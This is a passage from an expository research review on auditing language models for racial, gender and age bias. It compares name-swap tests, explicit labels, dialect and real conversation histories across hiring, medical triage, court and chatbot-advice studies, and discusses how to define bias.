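The Texas classifier therefore shows that the redacted applications contained information about race and gender, but not that GPT-3.5 used it. The remaining gap could come from inferred race or gender, real differences in qualifications, a style of speaking that the model scores too low, or chance. Telling these apart would have required a separate measure of how good each teacher was.

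### Is a name swap a conservative test?

Gaebler and colleagues call name swaps "typically a conservative measure of disparate impact". They imagine a model that deletes names and pronouns before it rates anyone. A name-swap test would correctly find no name effect, but the model could still penalize people for anything else in their applications that reveals their group.

However, a name effect understates the observed gap only when the content effect points the same way. If the two point in opposite directions, the name effect can be larger than the gap or have the opposite sign, so it isn't a lower bound on the gap. In the Texas data, the name swaps showed an advantage for minority applicants, even though White applicants did better at a cut-off of 4.

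The models in the preprint date from 2023 or early 2024, and the published version adds three from mid-2024. Gao and colleagues, among others, have since run name swaps on newer models with other resumes, but nobody appears to have repeated both measurements on the Texas applications. The study's result may not hold for other models. Vohra and Ravikiran place the study among several in which models rated applicants one at a time, with conflicting results on whether models favor or penalize minorities.

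### Emergency patients

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) combined name swaps with real outcomes in medicine, using records of more than 9,300 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The researchers gave five models each patient's symptoms, vital signs, medications, age, race and gender, and asked them to rate the urgency of the case on a five-level scale. The records contained no names, so the researchers invented first names that fit the recorded race and gender. They then changed the gender and the name together and asked again.

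The urgency level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of the pairs, depending on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the female version received the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the male version. Yet DeepSeek's ratings were about equally well calibrated for men and women, with a gap of 0.013, when Young and Matthews compared them with actual hospital admissions. An auditor who made only that comparison could have missed the effect of gender on the ratings.

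Both results can be right. Calibration compares real men with real women, whose symptoms and chances of admission may differ, while the swap compares two versions of one patient's record. Admission is also an imperfect standard, because doctors may admit men and women with the same symptoms at different rates.

Blinding had a different purpose here than in Texas. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in only 0.5% of the pairs, down from 11.7% and close to the 0.4% from rerunning the same text. This was expected, because the two versions are almost identical without those details. The drop confirms that the model was reacting to them, but it does not measure the gap between real men and women, whereas Gaebler and colleagues did measure a gap between real groups after blinding.

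### Names swapped in court records

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) made swaps in both real and invented records and compared the results. They wrote 3,000 short descriptions of decisions in ten areas, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. Within each pair, they changed a name or other sign of identity, the prestige of a source, or the wording of a fact, and counted how often the model's decision flipped.

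Basu and Chakraborty checked their invented cases against real ones by writing another 300 descriptions from the records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. These descriptions kept the defendants' actual charges, ages and numbers of prior offenses. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of the 200 identity swaps. On the invented criminal justice cases, eleven models pooled changed their decisions in 3.7% of swaps. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that their invented cases give a conservative estimate of real-world bias.

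That conclusion is weak because the comparison changes both the text and the models. GPT-5.2 is only one of the eleven models in the pool, and some of the others almost never changed a decision. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge this limitation. Each model saw only about ten invented criminal justice cases with an identity swap, so GPT-5.2's result on those would be too imprecise to be useful. Its results across all ten areas are a better guide, although they include decisions outside criminal justice.

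| What changed | GPT-5.2, COMPAS cases | Eleven models, invented criminal justice cases | GPT-5.2, invented cases in all ten areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or other sign of identity | 7.5% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Prestige of a source | 14.0% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Wording of a fact | 16.0% | 1.8% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.2 was less stable on the COMPAS cases whatever the researchers changed. The real cases may have been closer calls, so any small edit could change the decision. That would raise the flip rate for names even if the model were no more biased about race.

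The two identity results also rest on few flips, 15 in 200 pairs (7.5%) and about 4 in 110 (3.7%). A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Basu and Chakraborty estimated that around 5% of decisions flip when only punctuation or a synonym changes. The 3.7% rate is below that level, and the 95% interval for the 7.5% rate, from 4.6% to 12.0%, just includes it. A flip rate also doesn't show which group fared worse, because flips in opposite directions count the same.

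The researchers assigned the identities in the COMPAS cases just as they did in the invented ones, so both results are name effects. Even with the same model on both sides, this comparison could not show how a name swap differs from data on real groups. To measure an observed gap, the researchers would have had to leave the records unchanged and compare GPT-5.2's decisions for actual Black and White defendants.

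Other medical studies offer better ways to test whether real text matters. According to Young and Matthews, Omar and colleagues ran nine models on 500 real and 500 synthetic emergency cases, each with 32 demographic variations. *DeVisE* (2025) changed the demographic details in two versions of notes about the same intensive-care patients, the original and one written from a template. Keeping the patients the same makes it easier to attribute a difference to the style of the text. Both studies still compare assigned identities, however.

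### Why use the same records?

When one study finds a small name effect and another finds a large observed gap, the results could differ because the studies used different models, instructions, tasks or people. Testing the same records both ways, with one model and the same instructions, rules out these explanations. The auditor can then see whether names and content reinforce or offset each other.

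The split also helps an auditor choose a remedy. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain adverse decisions to the people affected, such as applicants denied credit. The models wrote each explanation three times, once with the person's actual group stated, once with it withheld and once with it swapped for another. The records covered 100 people from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education.

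Explanations for some groups were more often unfaithful to the actual reasons for the decision, because those groups' records more often contained details, other than the group itself, that prompted plausible but false statements. Using a more faithful model removed this gap. Models also gave some groups less explanation or a more negative tone when given the person's group, and withholding the group mostly fixed that. A swap test alone would have missed the gap in faithfulness, and comparing groups without a swap would not have shown which remedy to use.

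Few studies have made both kinds of comparison on the same records. The essay-feedback study by Tan and colleagues is another.

| Study | Records | How the researchers knew the group | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 teaching applications | A coder watched videos | Name, pronouns, title |
| Young and Matthews | Over 9,300 emergency visits | Hospital records | Stated gender and an invented name |
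| Van den Bulck and colleagues | 400 people in four datasets | Existing datasets | Stated group |
| Tan and colleagues | 600 student essays | Student data supplied with the essays | Added label or name |

Only the Texas study had a model make hiring recommendations from complete applications, and it lacked the applicants' self-reported race and gender. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) does use such data, comparing several models' scores for real candidates who had declared their race or gender. By swapping the names on resumes like those, an auditor could measure both the observed gap between self-identified groups and the effect of names for the same people.

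## Do names and real conversation histories lead to the same conclusions about a chatbot?

A chatbot may have a user's name in its memory, and it also has what the user has already written in the conversation. Researchers can compare these two cues by putting either one before the same advice question and seeing how the answers change. The name comes from a list, and the earlier conversation comes from a real person whose race, gender and age are on record.

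### Where the conversations come from

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between paid participants and 21 language models. The 1,500 participants were English speakers born in 75 countries. In a survey, they gave their age and gender and described their ethnicity and religion in their own words. The researchers then sorted these descriptions into broader categories.

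Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. As a result, PRISM contains a lot about abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. The subjects participants chose varied somewhat by group. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants did.

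The Community Alignment Dataset gives testers more control over the subject of conversation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected it from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who repeatedly chose the best of four replies. The researchers supplied many of the opening messages, and participants wrote all the later ones. At least ten people responded to each of 2,582 opening messages, so a tester can compare people who started from the same request. Their histories may still contain different replies, because the researchers deliberately offered replies that reflected different values.

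### Real histories before a fixed question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) were the first to use PRISM conversations as a cue, in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They wrote questions about medical care, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and placed every PRISM conversation before every question. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

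Kearney and colleagues first measured the share of questions on which a model answered two groups significantly differently. Llama 3 did so for Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But they had kept the medical and legal questions that each model was most uncertain about. Almost any difference in the prompt can change such an answer, so the share would probably be lower for everyday questions.

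They also tested whether the differences went in the same direction across a whole topic. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users and were more likely to advise most non-White groups to seek medical care. The salary gaps were small. The largest was just over $400, about 0.5% of an $80,000 salary. Across identity groups, the two models' biases tended to go in the same direction on medical questions (a correlation of 0.68) but in opposite directions on legal ones (−0.52).

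The vast majority of the Black participants in PRISM are from Africa. A name-swap test with distinctively Black American names concerns a different population, so its result could differ from the PRISM result even if the model treated names and conversations alike. Some participants may also have stated their race or gender in their conversations, and the researchers did not separate these cases from those where the writing gave only subtler cues.

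### Four kinds of cue on the same questions

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names and histories directly. (This is the new title of their paper on demographic probing, first posted in January 2026.) They took 501 questions about healthcare, salaries and law from the set by Kearney and colleagues, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying the wording, jobs and cities. They then added cues for Black and White men and women in the United States:

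- **Names:** a first name in the chatbot's memory, from the lists by Tzioumis, by Elder and Hayes, or by Rosenman and colleagues.
- **Explicit labels:** a note in memory such as "User is a Black male".
- **Histories:** an earlier conversation by an American in PRISM or the Community Alignment Dataset.
- **Dialect:** the question itself, rewritten in African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

Three models, Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, received 14.8 million such prompts. Many of the prompts reused the same conversations, so they provide less evidence about how people write than 14.8 million separate conversations would. The healthcare test with PRISM histories used 888,000 prompts but only 200 conversations, 50 for each combination of race and gender. Each conversation was placed before 4,440 questions.

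Tonneau and colleagues assess the cues with two ideas from psychological measurement. Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree, so two anxiety questionnaires should rank people similarly. Discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure separates things that should differ, so an anxiety questionnaire should give different results from one for depression. If names, labels, histories and dialect all measure how a chatbot treats Black users, they should change its answers in similar ways, and those changes should differ from the ones that cues for White users produce.

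For each question, the researchers subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with the cue. They then correlated these changes across questions. A correlation of 1 means two cues changed the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns were unrelated.

| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Histories from the two datasets | 0.92 |
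| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Histories and other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

Convergence was therefore strong within each kind of cue and weaker between kinds. Discriminant validity looked worse, because the answers depended more on how the researchers indicated race than on which race they indicated. The changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, but the changes for a single group correlated at only 0.66 on average across different kinds of cue.

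The highest of these correlations are less informative than they look, because every change is measured from the same baseline, the answers given without a cue. Each question had at most three baseline answers, which the models chose partly at random. If names had no effect, the average over many names would be close to the model's true average, and the measured change would be mostly random error in the baseline. All the name lists would share that error, so their changes would correlate almost perfectly.

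This problem raises the lower correlations too, so the disagreement between histories and names is probably real. The dialect results have another source of error, because each question had only one AAVE version. If neither dialect nor names had an effect, and the errors in the dialect answers and the baseline were equally large, the dialect and name results would have a correlation of 1/√2, about 0.71. The observed correlation is only 0.49, which suggests that dialect changes the answers differently from names.

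The 0.98 between groups also has a reassuring explanation. The right answers to these questions do not depend on race, so a fair chatbot should give Black and White users the same ones. Low discriminant validity would be a flaw in a questionnaire meant to separate anxiety from depression, but here it could mean either that the cues fail to convey race or that the chatbot detects race but does not use it in its answers.

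### How often the models recognized a Black user

To find out which, Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue that each model classified as "Black".

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0 | 9.7 |
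| Name, depending on the list | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| PRISM history | 1.7 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Community Alignment history | 0.13 | 0 | 0.20 |

These rates for names are far below the 90% that most models reached in the Texas teacher-hiring study. That study used full names, while the chatbots had only a first name.

If a chatbot rarely infers race from names, the measured effect of a name can be small, just as wrong labels shrink a gap. With the best list, Llama classified about 11% of users with Black names as Black, compared with fewer than 2% of users with White names. If names affected its advice only through this classification, the measured gap would be about a tenth of the gap between users it classified as Black and users it classified as White. A result near zero would still be correct for users when the chatbot has only their first name, but it would not show how the chatbot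 treats someone who mentions being Black.

Llama's guess about the user's race predicted its medical advice better than the actual cue did. It recommended care about 5 percentage points more often when it had classified the user as Black than as White. After accounting for the guess, the cue made a difference of only 0.4 points. This is a correlation, however, and a model's stated guess may not match what affected its advice.

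Cues also change the prompt in ways that have nothing to do with race. Adding a conversation history lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 with PRISM and 288 with the Community Alignment Dataset, and raised its reading level by about five school grades. Reading level significantly predicted the answers for every model and topic, and the topic of the conversation history may also affect them.

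### When the direction of the gap reverses

For each model and topic, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome under Black cues by the average under White cues. The outcome was the share of "yes" answers for healthcare and legal questions, and the recommended amount for salary questions. A ratio above 1 means a higher outcome for Black users. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios that any cue produced.

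| Topic | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.993 to 1.077 |
| Legal | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 0.959 to 1.024 |
| Salary | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.920 to 1.006 | 0.999 to 1.018 |

The researchers counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% intervals did not overlap. They found a reversal in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, all except OLMo2 on healthcare. For gender, they also found a reversal in eight of the nine.

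Some reversals are much clearer than others. On legal questions, one cue lowered GPT-5.2's rate of "yes" answers for Black users by 4% relative to White users, while another raised it by 2%. Llama's highest ratio on legal questions rounds to 1.000, which is almost no gap, so its cues differed more in whether they showed a gap than in which group it favored.

Tonneau and colleagues also compared the result from each cue with the result that most cues produced. The two differed in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The researchers conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That is too strong, because "no difference" was a possible result, so in some of these cases one result showed a gap and the other showed none.

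For race, dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations and conversation histories did in five, while names rarely did. But the three name lists supplied three of the seven or eight votes each time and nearly always agreed with one another, which made the majority more likely to match them. The names' agreement with the majority is therefore not evidence that they give the most accurate results.

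### Dialect as a cue

Unlike the other cues, dialect changes the user's request itself. A name-swap test would keep the dialect fixed, so the dialect's influence is part of the content effect defined in the first section.

Earlier research had found large effects of dialect. According to Kearney and colleagues, *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, found that models shown tweets by criminal defendants tended to sentence speakers of AAVE more severely than speakers of Standard American English. Hofmann is also a senior author on the comparison of four cues. Törnberg's annotation study also found that dialect affected judgments of who is hireable far more than names did.

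The effect depends on the task. Kearney and colleagues also cite research by Kantharuban and colleagues, who found no significant difference between the two dialects when models recommended universities and places to live.

GPT-5 nano produced the AAVE questions in the comparison of cues by translating the standard versions, so they did not come from real users. For example, it turned "I have had tremors for a week" into "I been having tremors for a week". A native speaker then checked all 546 phrases that made up the questions and corrected two. Translation keeps the meaning the same, but many Black Americans don't speak AAVE, and those who do may not write to a chatbot this way.

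The dialect comparison is also less balanced than the name comparison. Black names can be paired with White names, but the researchers had no dialect specific to White Americans, so they compared AAVE with the standard question with no cue. The measured gap is therefore between AAVE and standard English, regardless of the writer's race.

OLMo2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Its salary recommendations were about 8% lower when the question was in AAVE. A model can evidently react to dialect without identifying the speaker's race, and the lower recommendation would affect anyone who writes in AAVE.

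Dialect and explicit profiles also had different effects on whether models refused to answer, as Haq and Saldías found in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

### Six cues and seven models

Weeber and colleagues made a broader comparison, which covered gender, race and age and used 10.5 million responses. They tested GPT-4o-mini and two models each from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They gave each model names and explicit statements either in the system prompt, where the chatbot's operator gives instructions, or in a message from the user. The other two cues were conversations generated by language models and human conversations from PRISM in which people did not mention their race, gender or age.

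The 1,666 questions included 500 from the set by Kearney and colleagues. The models also had to judge 500 medical claims as true or false, write about political issues, and decide who was at fault in 500 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe personal disputes.

Each cue was tested on eight tasks for three attributes, making 24 tests. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in one test, human histories in nine and explicit statements by the user in 20. At the 1% threshold used, a cue with no effect would still produce at least one significant result in 24 tests about a fifth of the time, so the single result for names is weak evidence of any effect.

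Histories showed a difference between groups in nine of the 24 combinations. Another cue reproduced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine, and it was a different cue each time. In 12 of the 15 combinations where histories showed no difference, at least one other cue did show one. Names in the system prompt agreed with histories in at least 14 of the 24 combinations because neither showed a difference, but they missed at least eight of the nine differences that appeared with histories.

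Two of the tasks show how much the racial gap can vary. The table gives the result for White users minus the result for Black users, in percentage points, with an asterisk marking significant differences. The result is how often the model agreed with the forum's verdict in the Reddit task, and how often it told the user to seek care in the medical advice task.

| Cue | Reddit disputes | Medical advice |
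|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement by the user | +4.0* | −8.9* |
| Explicit statement in the system prompt | +1.1* | −5.3* |
| Human history | −1.2* | −1.3* |
| Generated history | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Name given by the user | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Name in the system prompt | +0.1 | −0.2 |

On the Reddit disputes, explicit statements made the models more accurate for White users, while human histories made them more accurate for Black users. Names produced almost no gap. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit statement as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer, even when race is irrelevant to the question.

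The results for age fit that explanation. Models recommended salaries $7,849 higher to users who gave their age as 55 or over than to users aged 18 to 34. Each question already described the applicant's experience, but a model might still assume that an older applicant has more. With human histories, the models recommended $177 less to the older group, a difference that was not significant.

The nine differences for human histories need some caution because the study used only five conversations for each group. On the Reddit disputes, the models gave about 52,500 answers per group after those five conversations, and the significance test treated every answer as a separate observation. One unusual conversation could therefore produce a significant difference between groups. Five other conversations might produce different results, and the choice of conversations could also explain some of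 the disagreement with the other cues.

### How cues can correlate above 0.9 and still disagree

Weeber and colleagues also found that the results under different cues were very strongly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96. This can be true even though the verdicts conflict and Tonneau and colleagues reported lower correlations, as an invented example shows. A chatbot answers four questions about whether to see a doctor, and the table gives the percentage of "yes" answers under two cues.

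| Symptom | Black users, cue 1 | White users, cue 1 | Black users, cue 2 | White users, cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 98 | 95 | 94 | 97 |
| Rash for a week | 72 | 68 | 69 | 73 |
| Headache for two days | 41 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Tiredness after a bad night | 13 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| **Average** | **56** | **53** | **53** | **56** |

Both cues produce high figures for chest pain and low ones for tiredness. Across the eight pairs of figures, the ordinary correlation between the cues is 0.99, and the rank correlation, which Weeber and colleagues used, is about 0.9. Yet the two cues produce 3-point racial gaps in opposite directions. Correlating the gaps question by question, instead of the answers, gives −1.

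Most of the variation is between questions, which differ by up to 85 points for the same group and cue, but a finding of bias depends on differences of only 2 to 4 points. The high correlation mainly reflects that the chatbot treats chest pain as more urgent than tiredness under either cue.

Tonneau and colleagues removed much of this variation by subtracting the answers the model gave without a cue, so their correlations are lower. But a cue can change the answers for both groups in the same way, so even these correlations don't measure whether the racial gaps agree. To check whether two cues lead to the same conclusion, an auditor has to compare the gaps directly, taking their margins of error into account.

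### Where the cues agree

In the comparison by Tonneau and colleagues, names and real conversation histories lead to the same conclusion on one point, as both tend to show little or no average difference between Black and White users. This is consistent with the near-absence of name effects in the study by Weeber and colleagues and with the very low stereotype rates from name swaps in real ChatGPT requests. The larger gaps come mostly from explicit labels and dialect.

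This is compatible with the racial bias that Kearney and colleagues found using PRISM, because the two studies differ more in how they describe the gap than in how large it is. A salary gap of 0.5% can be statistically significant in a large test and still give a ratio of 0.995, which counts as near parity.

Results on medical advice also partly agree. In Weeber and colleagues' study, explicit statements by the user and human histories both led the models to recommend care more often to Black users than to White users, but the gap was about seven times as large with explicit statements. Kearney and colleagues tested other models and found a difference in the same direction for most non-White groups. Both studies took their histories from PRISM, so this is not independent confirmation from a second set of people.

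Conversation histories provide evidence about non-binary users that names cannot. On the Reddit disputes, the models were 4.1 points less accurate for non-binary users than for women when users stated their gender, and 2 points less accurate with human histories. With unisex names, the nearest available substitute, there was no significant difference. The histories also have gaps, because PRISM includes no non-binary participants who are Black or aged 55 or over.

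## Why do the results diverge, and does the difference count as bias?

A name-swap test and a comparison of real writers can give different results on the same model for at least four reasons. Each reason implies a different pattern in the data, so an auditor can partly tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model does not infer the writer's group from ordinary text | Explicit labels change the output more than real writing does, and the model does poorly when asked to guess the group |
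| Groups write about different things, or in different ways | Gaps appear even when the model cannot identify the group, and shrink among people who wrote about the same thing |
| The test makes the group unnaturally prominent | Stating a group changes the output, even for a group that people rarely mention, and the change fades when the cue is one detail among many |
| The right answers are biased | Gaps in error rates depend on who supplied the answers, while name effects stay the same |

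More than one cause can operate at once. Two earlier results point to differences in writing. Classifiers missed men's emotions more often than women's even when they weren't told the author's gender, and gaps between teaching applicants remained after researchers removed the names. Neither study tested which features of the text were responsible.

### Small gaps between groups, large gaps between conversations

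Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, looked for the cause in chatbot advice. Like Kearney and colleagues, they placed real conversations before fixed questions, using all 8,011 PRISM conversations and 26,521 English ones from the Community Alignment Dataset. The questions covered salaries, medical care, legal rights, government benefits and politics, with 50 on each topic. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered every question after every conversation.

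Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by $360 on average and $571 at most. On the yes-or-no questions, the average gap between the two groups furthest apart ranged from 0.75 percentage points for legal rights to 2.5 points for benefits. The largest gap was 4.9 points, about two and a half questions out of 50. Individual conversations differed far more, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 points on the yes-or-no questions.

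The contrast between $20,000 and $360 is less dramatic than it sounds, because the first figure is the difference between two extreme conversations and the second is the difference between two averages. Averages over many people always lie closer together than extremes. A fairer comparison, between typical pairs of users, appears below.

### Can a model tell who is writing?

Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a more powerful model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven facts about each user from PRISM conversations. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly on controversial topics. The table gives its F1 scores, which here amount to the percentage of users it classified correctly.

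| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group would have for only two of the seven attributes. Its guesses leaned heavily toward the largest groups, and it never guessed that a user was 55 or older.

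The conversations may still contain information about ethnicity or age despite these scores. Someone who always answers "White" is right 73.2% of the time without knowing anything about any individual. Someone who correctly identifies half of the Black users but mislabels a larger number of White users as Black would score lower, despite having some information.

A second test suggests that the models do pick up a little information about a user's group. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the group from the internal states of Gemma and Llama. When the probes had to separate two groups of equal size, the best scores were around 70, where guessing would give about 50. But a probe can find information that the model never uses in its advice, and Kimi gave no advice in this study. The evidence suggests that models infer group membership only weakly from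 real conversations, which would help explain why explicit labels usually have larger effects.

### What predicted the advice

To find out what drove the differences, Neplenbroek and colleagues used regression to predict each model's average answer after each conversation. The predictors were the user's stated groups, the topic, and measurements of the text such as emotion, politeness, length and types of word. The text measurements also included readability, which Tonneau and colleagues had already linked to the answers.

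With so many overlapping predictors, an ordinary regression can give large and unstable weights to features that matter little. The researchers therefore used a method called elastic net, which chooses the weights β to make this total as small as possible:

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ₁Σ|βⱼ| + λ₂Σβⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the model's average answer after conversation i, and ŷᵢ is the regression's prediction. The first term grows with the prediction errors and the other two grow with the weights, so giving a feature more weight helps only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the added penalty. The λ₁ term can push a weight to exactly zero, and the λ₂ term spreads weight across features that overlap. The researchers set λ₁ and λ₂ by repeatedly fitting the regression to four fifths of the data and checking it on the rest. They kept each participant's conversations on the same side of every split, so the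 regression could not do well merely by learning about individuals.

There were 30 regressions, one for each combination of three models, two datasets and five subjects. A topic had the largest weight in 27 of them, and the three exceptions all involved Qwen's answers after PRISM conversations. For Llama's salary advice after Community Alignment conversations, the regression accounted for 77.5% of the variation. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or job searches.

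The comparison favored topic because the researchers divided it much more finely than traits such as age. They counted each of the 560 supplied opening messages in the Community Alignment Dataset as a separate topic, but used only a few age bands. Topic's lead was generally smaller in PRISM, which has only 22 topic clusters, and 30% of PRISM conversations fit none of them.

### Same topic, different topic

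A simpler comparison doesn't depend on regression weights. Neplenbroek and colleagues took pairs of PRISM users and calculated how far apart their results were, depending on whether the two belonged to the same group and had discussed the same topic. For Gemma's salary recommendations, the average differences were:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Same group** | $1,494 | $1,678 |
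| **Different groups** | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds between $173 and $184, while changing the group adds between $3 and $14. The topic pattern held for all three models and all five subjects.

The table makes group look less important than it is because it leaves out the direction of each difference. When two people's results are already about $1,500 apart, a steady gap between their groups widens the difference in some pairs and narrows it in others. If salaries follow a bell curve within each group, a steady gap of $360 would raise the $1,494 difference by less than $30. By the same calculation, increases of $3 and $14 correspond to group gaps of roughly $130 and $260, while the increases for topic correspond to gaps of roughly $900, so topic still matters several times as much as group.

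Neither group nor topic accounts for most of the variation in recommendations. Two users from the same group who discussed the same broad topic still received recommendations $1,494 apart on average, presumably because of details in the conversation that 22 topic clusters can't capture.

### Why 14% leaves much unexplained

Models can treat groups differently because the groups talk about different topics, even if the model does not identify anyone's group. In PRISM, younger people talk more about job searches, models recommend lower salaries after such conversations, and younger people receive slightly lower recommendations. Women and non-binary people talk more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and they receive more liberal answers to political questions.

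If topic alone explained the differences in advice between groups, a user's group should stop predicting the advice once the regression includes topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted the regressions with and without topic and compared the weights on the demographic features. Adding topic reduced these weights by 14.4% (the median change in each regression, averaged across regressions). A weight of $100 on an age group would typically fall to about $86, so most of the association with age would remain.

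Even the 14% is a doubtful measure of topic's role. The average reduction was about 7% for PRISM, where people chose what to discuss, and about 21% for the Community Alignment Dataset, where the researchers had supplied the opening message in three quarters of the conversations. This is the opposite of what would be expected, since topic should explain more of the group gap where people choose their topics. Part of the larger reduction may come from the method, because adding hundreds of topics can change how strongly the elastic net shrinks all the other weights.

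Finer topic categories might explain more of the gap in PRISM. The rest could also come from style that the measurements missed, the chatbot's earlier replies, or a weak inference about the user. The regressions already included many measures of style before the researchers added topic, so the 14% is only what topic explains beyond those measures.

The researchers also tried to remove the gaps by telling Llama and Qwen to consider possible biases from stated or inferred user characteristics and to give fair advice. After PRISM conversations, the number of significant group differences on political questions fell from 13 to 1. It stayed at 10 for benefits and 12 for salaries, and the average salary gap barely changed, from $337 to $339. The salary result is consistent with a gap that comes from talk of budgets and job searches, because an instruction about user characteristics doesn't address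 those topics. The political gap may have a different cause.

### Unnatural cues and biased answers

The other two causes explain narrower parts of the divergence. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted words for race into templates, such as a neutral description of a cartoonist's job, and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Across three sets of templates, many models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative at unusually high rates.

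Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects real hostility to White people. American writers often mention race when a person isn't White and leave it out when the person is, a pattern linguists call markedness. "White president" is therefore a rarer phrase than "Black president", and the unusual wording may be affecting the model's output. This is a hypothesis, and they did not test it by changing the training data.

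A name is less likely than an explicit label to seem unnaturally prominent, because every resume has a name. In the chatbot studies, names had smaller effects than explicit labels. Unnatural prominence is therefore a better explanation for large label effects than for name effects.

Biased reference answers can explain a divergence only where the auditor counts errors. They may distort essay audits, which rely on human graders, but they cannot explain gaps in salary advice, which nobody scored as right or wrong. Prejudiced raters also cannot explain the gap on TalkLife, because the writers tagged their own moods.

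### Is bias only a reaction to the group signal?

Suppose a chatbot recommends lower salaries to younger people only because they have been talking about job searches. Whether this counts as bias against them depends on how one thinks a fair model should treat them, and more data on the cause will not answer that question.

On one view, only a reaction to the group signal is bias, so a name effect counts and a content effect does not. This fits the ordinary idea of being treated worse *because of* race. It also fits a 2020 US Supreme Court decision on sex discrimination at work, which described a test in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). A name swap is nearly the same test. The view also assigns responsibility plausibly, since a grader who would give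 an essay the same mark under any name has not mistreated the student, even if the student's school did.

A neutral rule can pass on somebody else's discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give the example of criminal records. If police discriminate, equally qualified Black applicants will have more records, and an employer who treats every record alike will still reject more Black applicants. A name-swap test would not detect this disparity, because it changes the name and leaves the record the same.

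Bohren and colleagues also ran two field experiments on how such effects build up. In one, employers discriminated more against inexperienced Black workers, which made it harder for those workers to gain the experience that later employers rewarded. In the other, differences in the language of recommendation letters for men and women led to a gender gap in hiring for science and technology jobs.

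### Or any gap that a group bears?

These cases support a broader view that any gap in outcomes or errors counts as bias, however it arises. An applicant who loses a job because of a biased letter is no better off than one who loses it because of a name. If software for detecting distress misses distressed men more often than distressed women, it fails those men whether or not it detects their gender.

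People who object to counting every gap as bias usually cite Berkeley's graduate admissions figures from the 1970s, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) discuss in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, women were accepted at about the same rate as men or slightly more often, but they applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. If every gap is bias, the university was biased against women even though its individual departments showed no such pattern. Equal outcomes can also mislead, as in the invented case from the first section in which a name effect and a content effect cancel.

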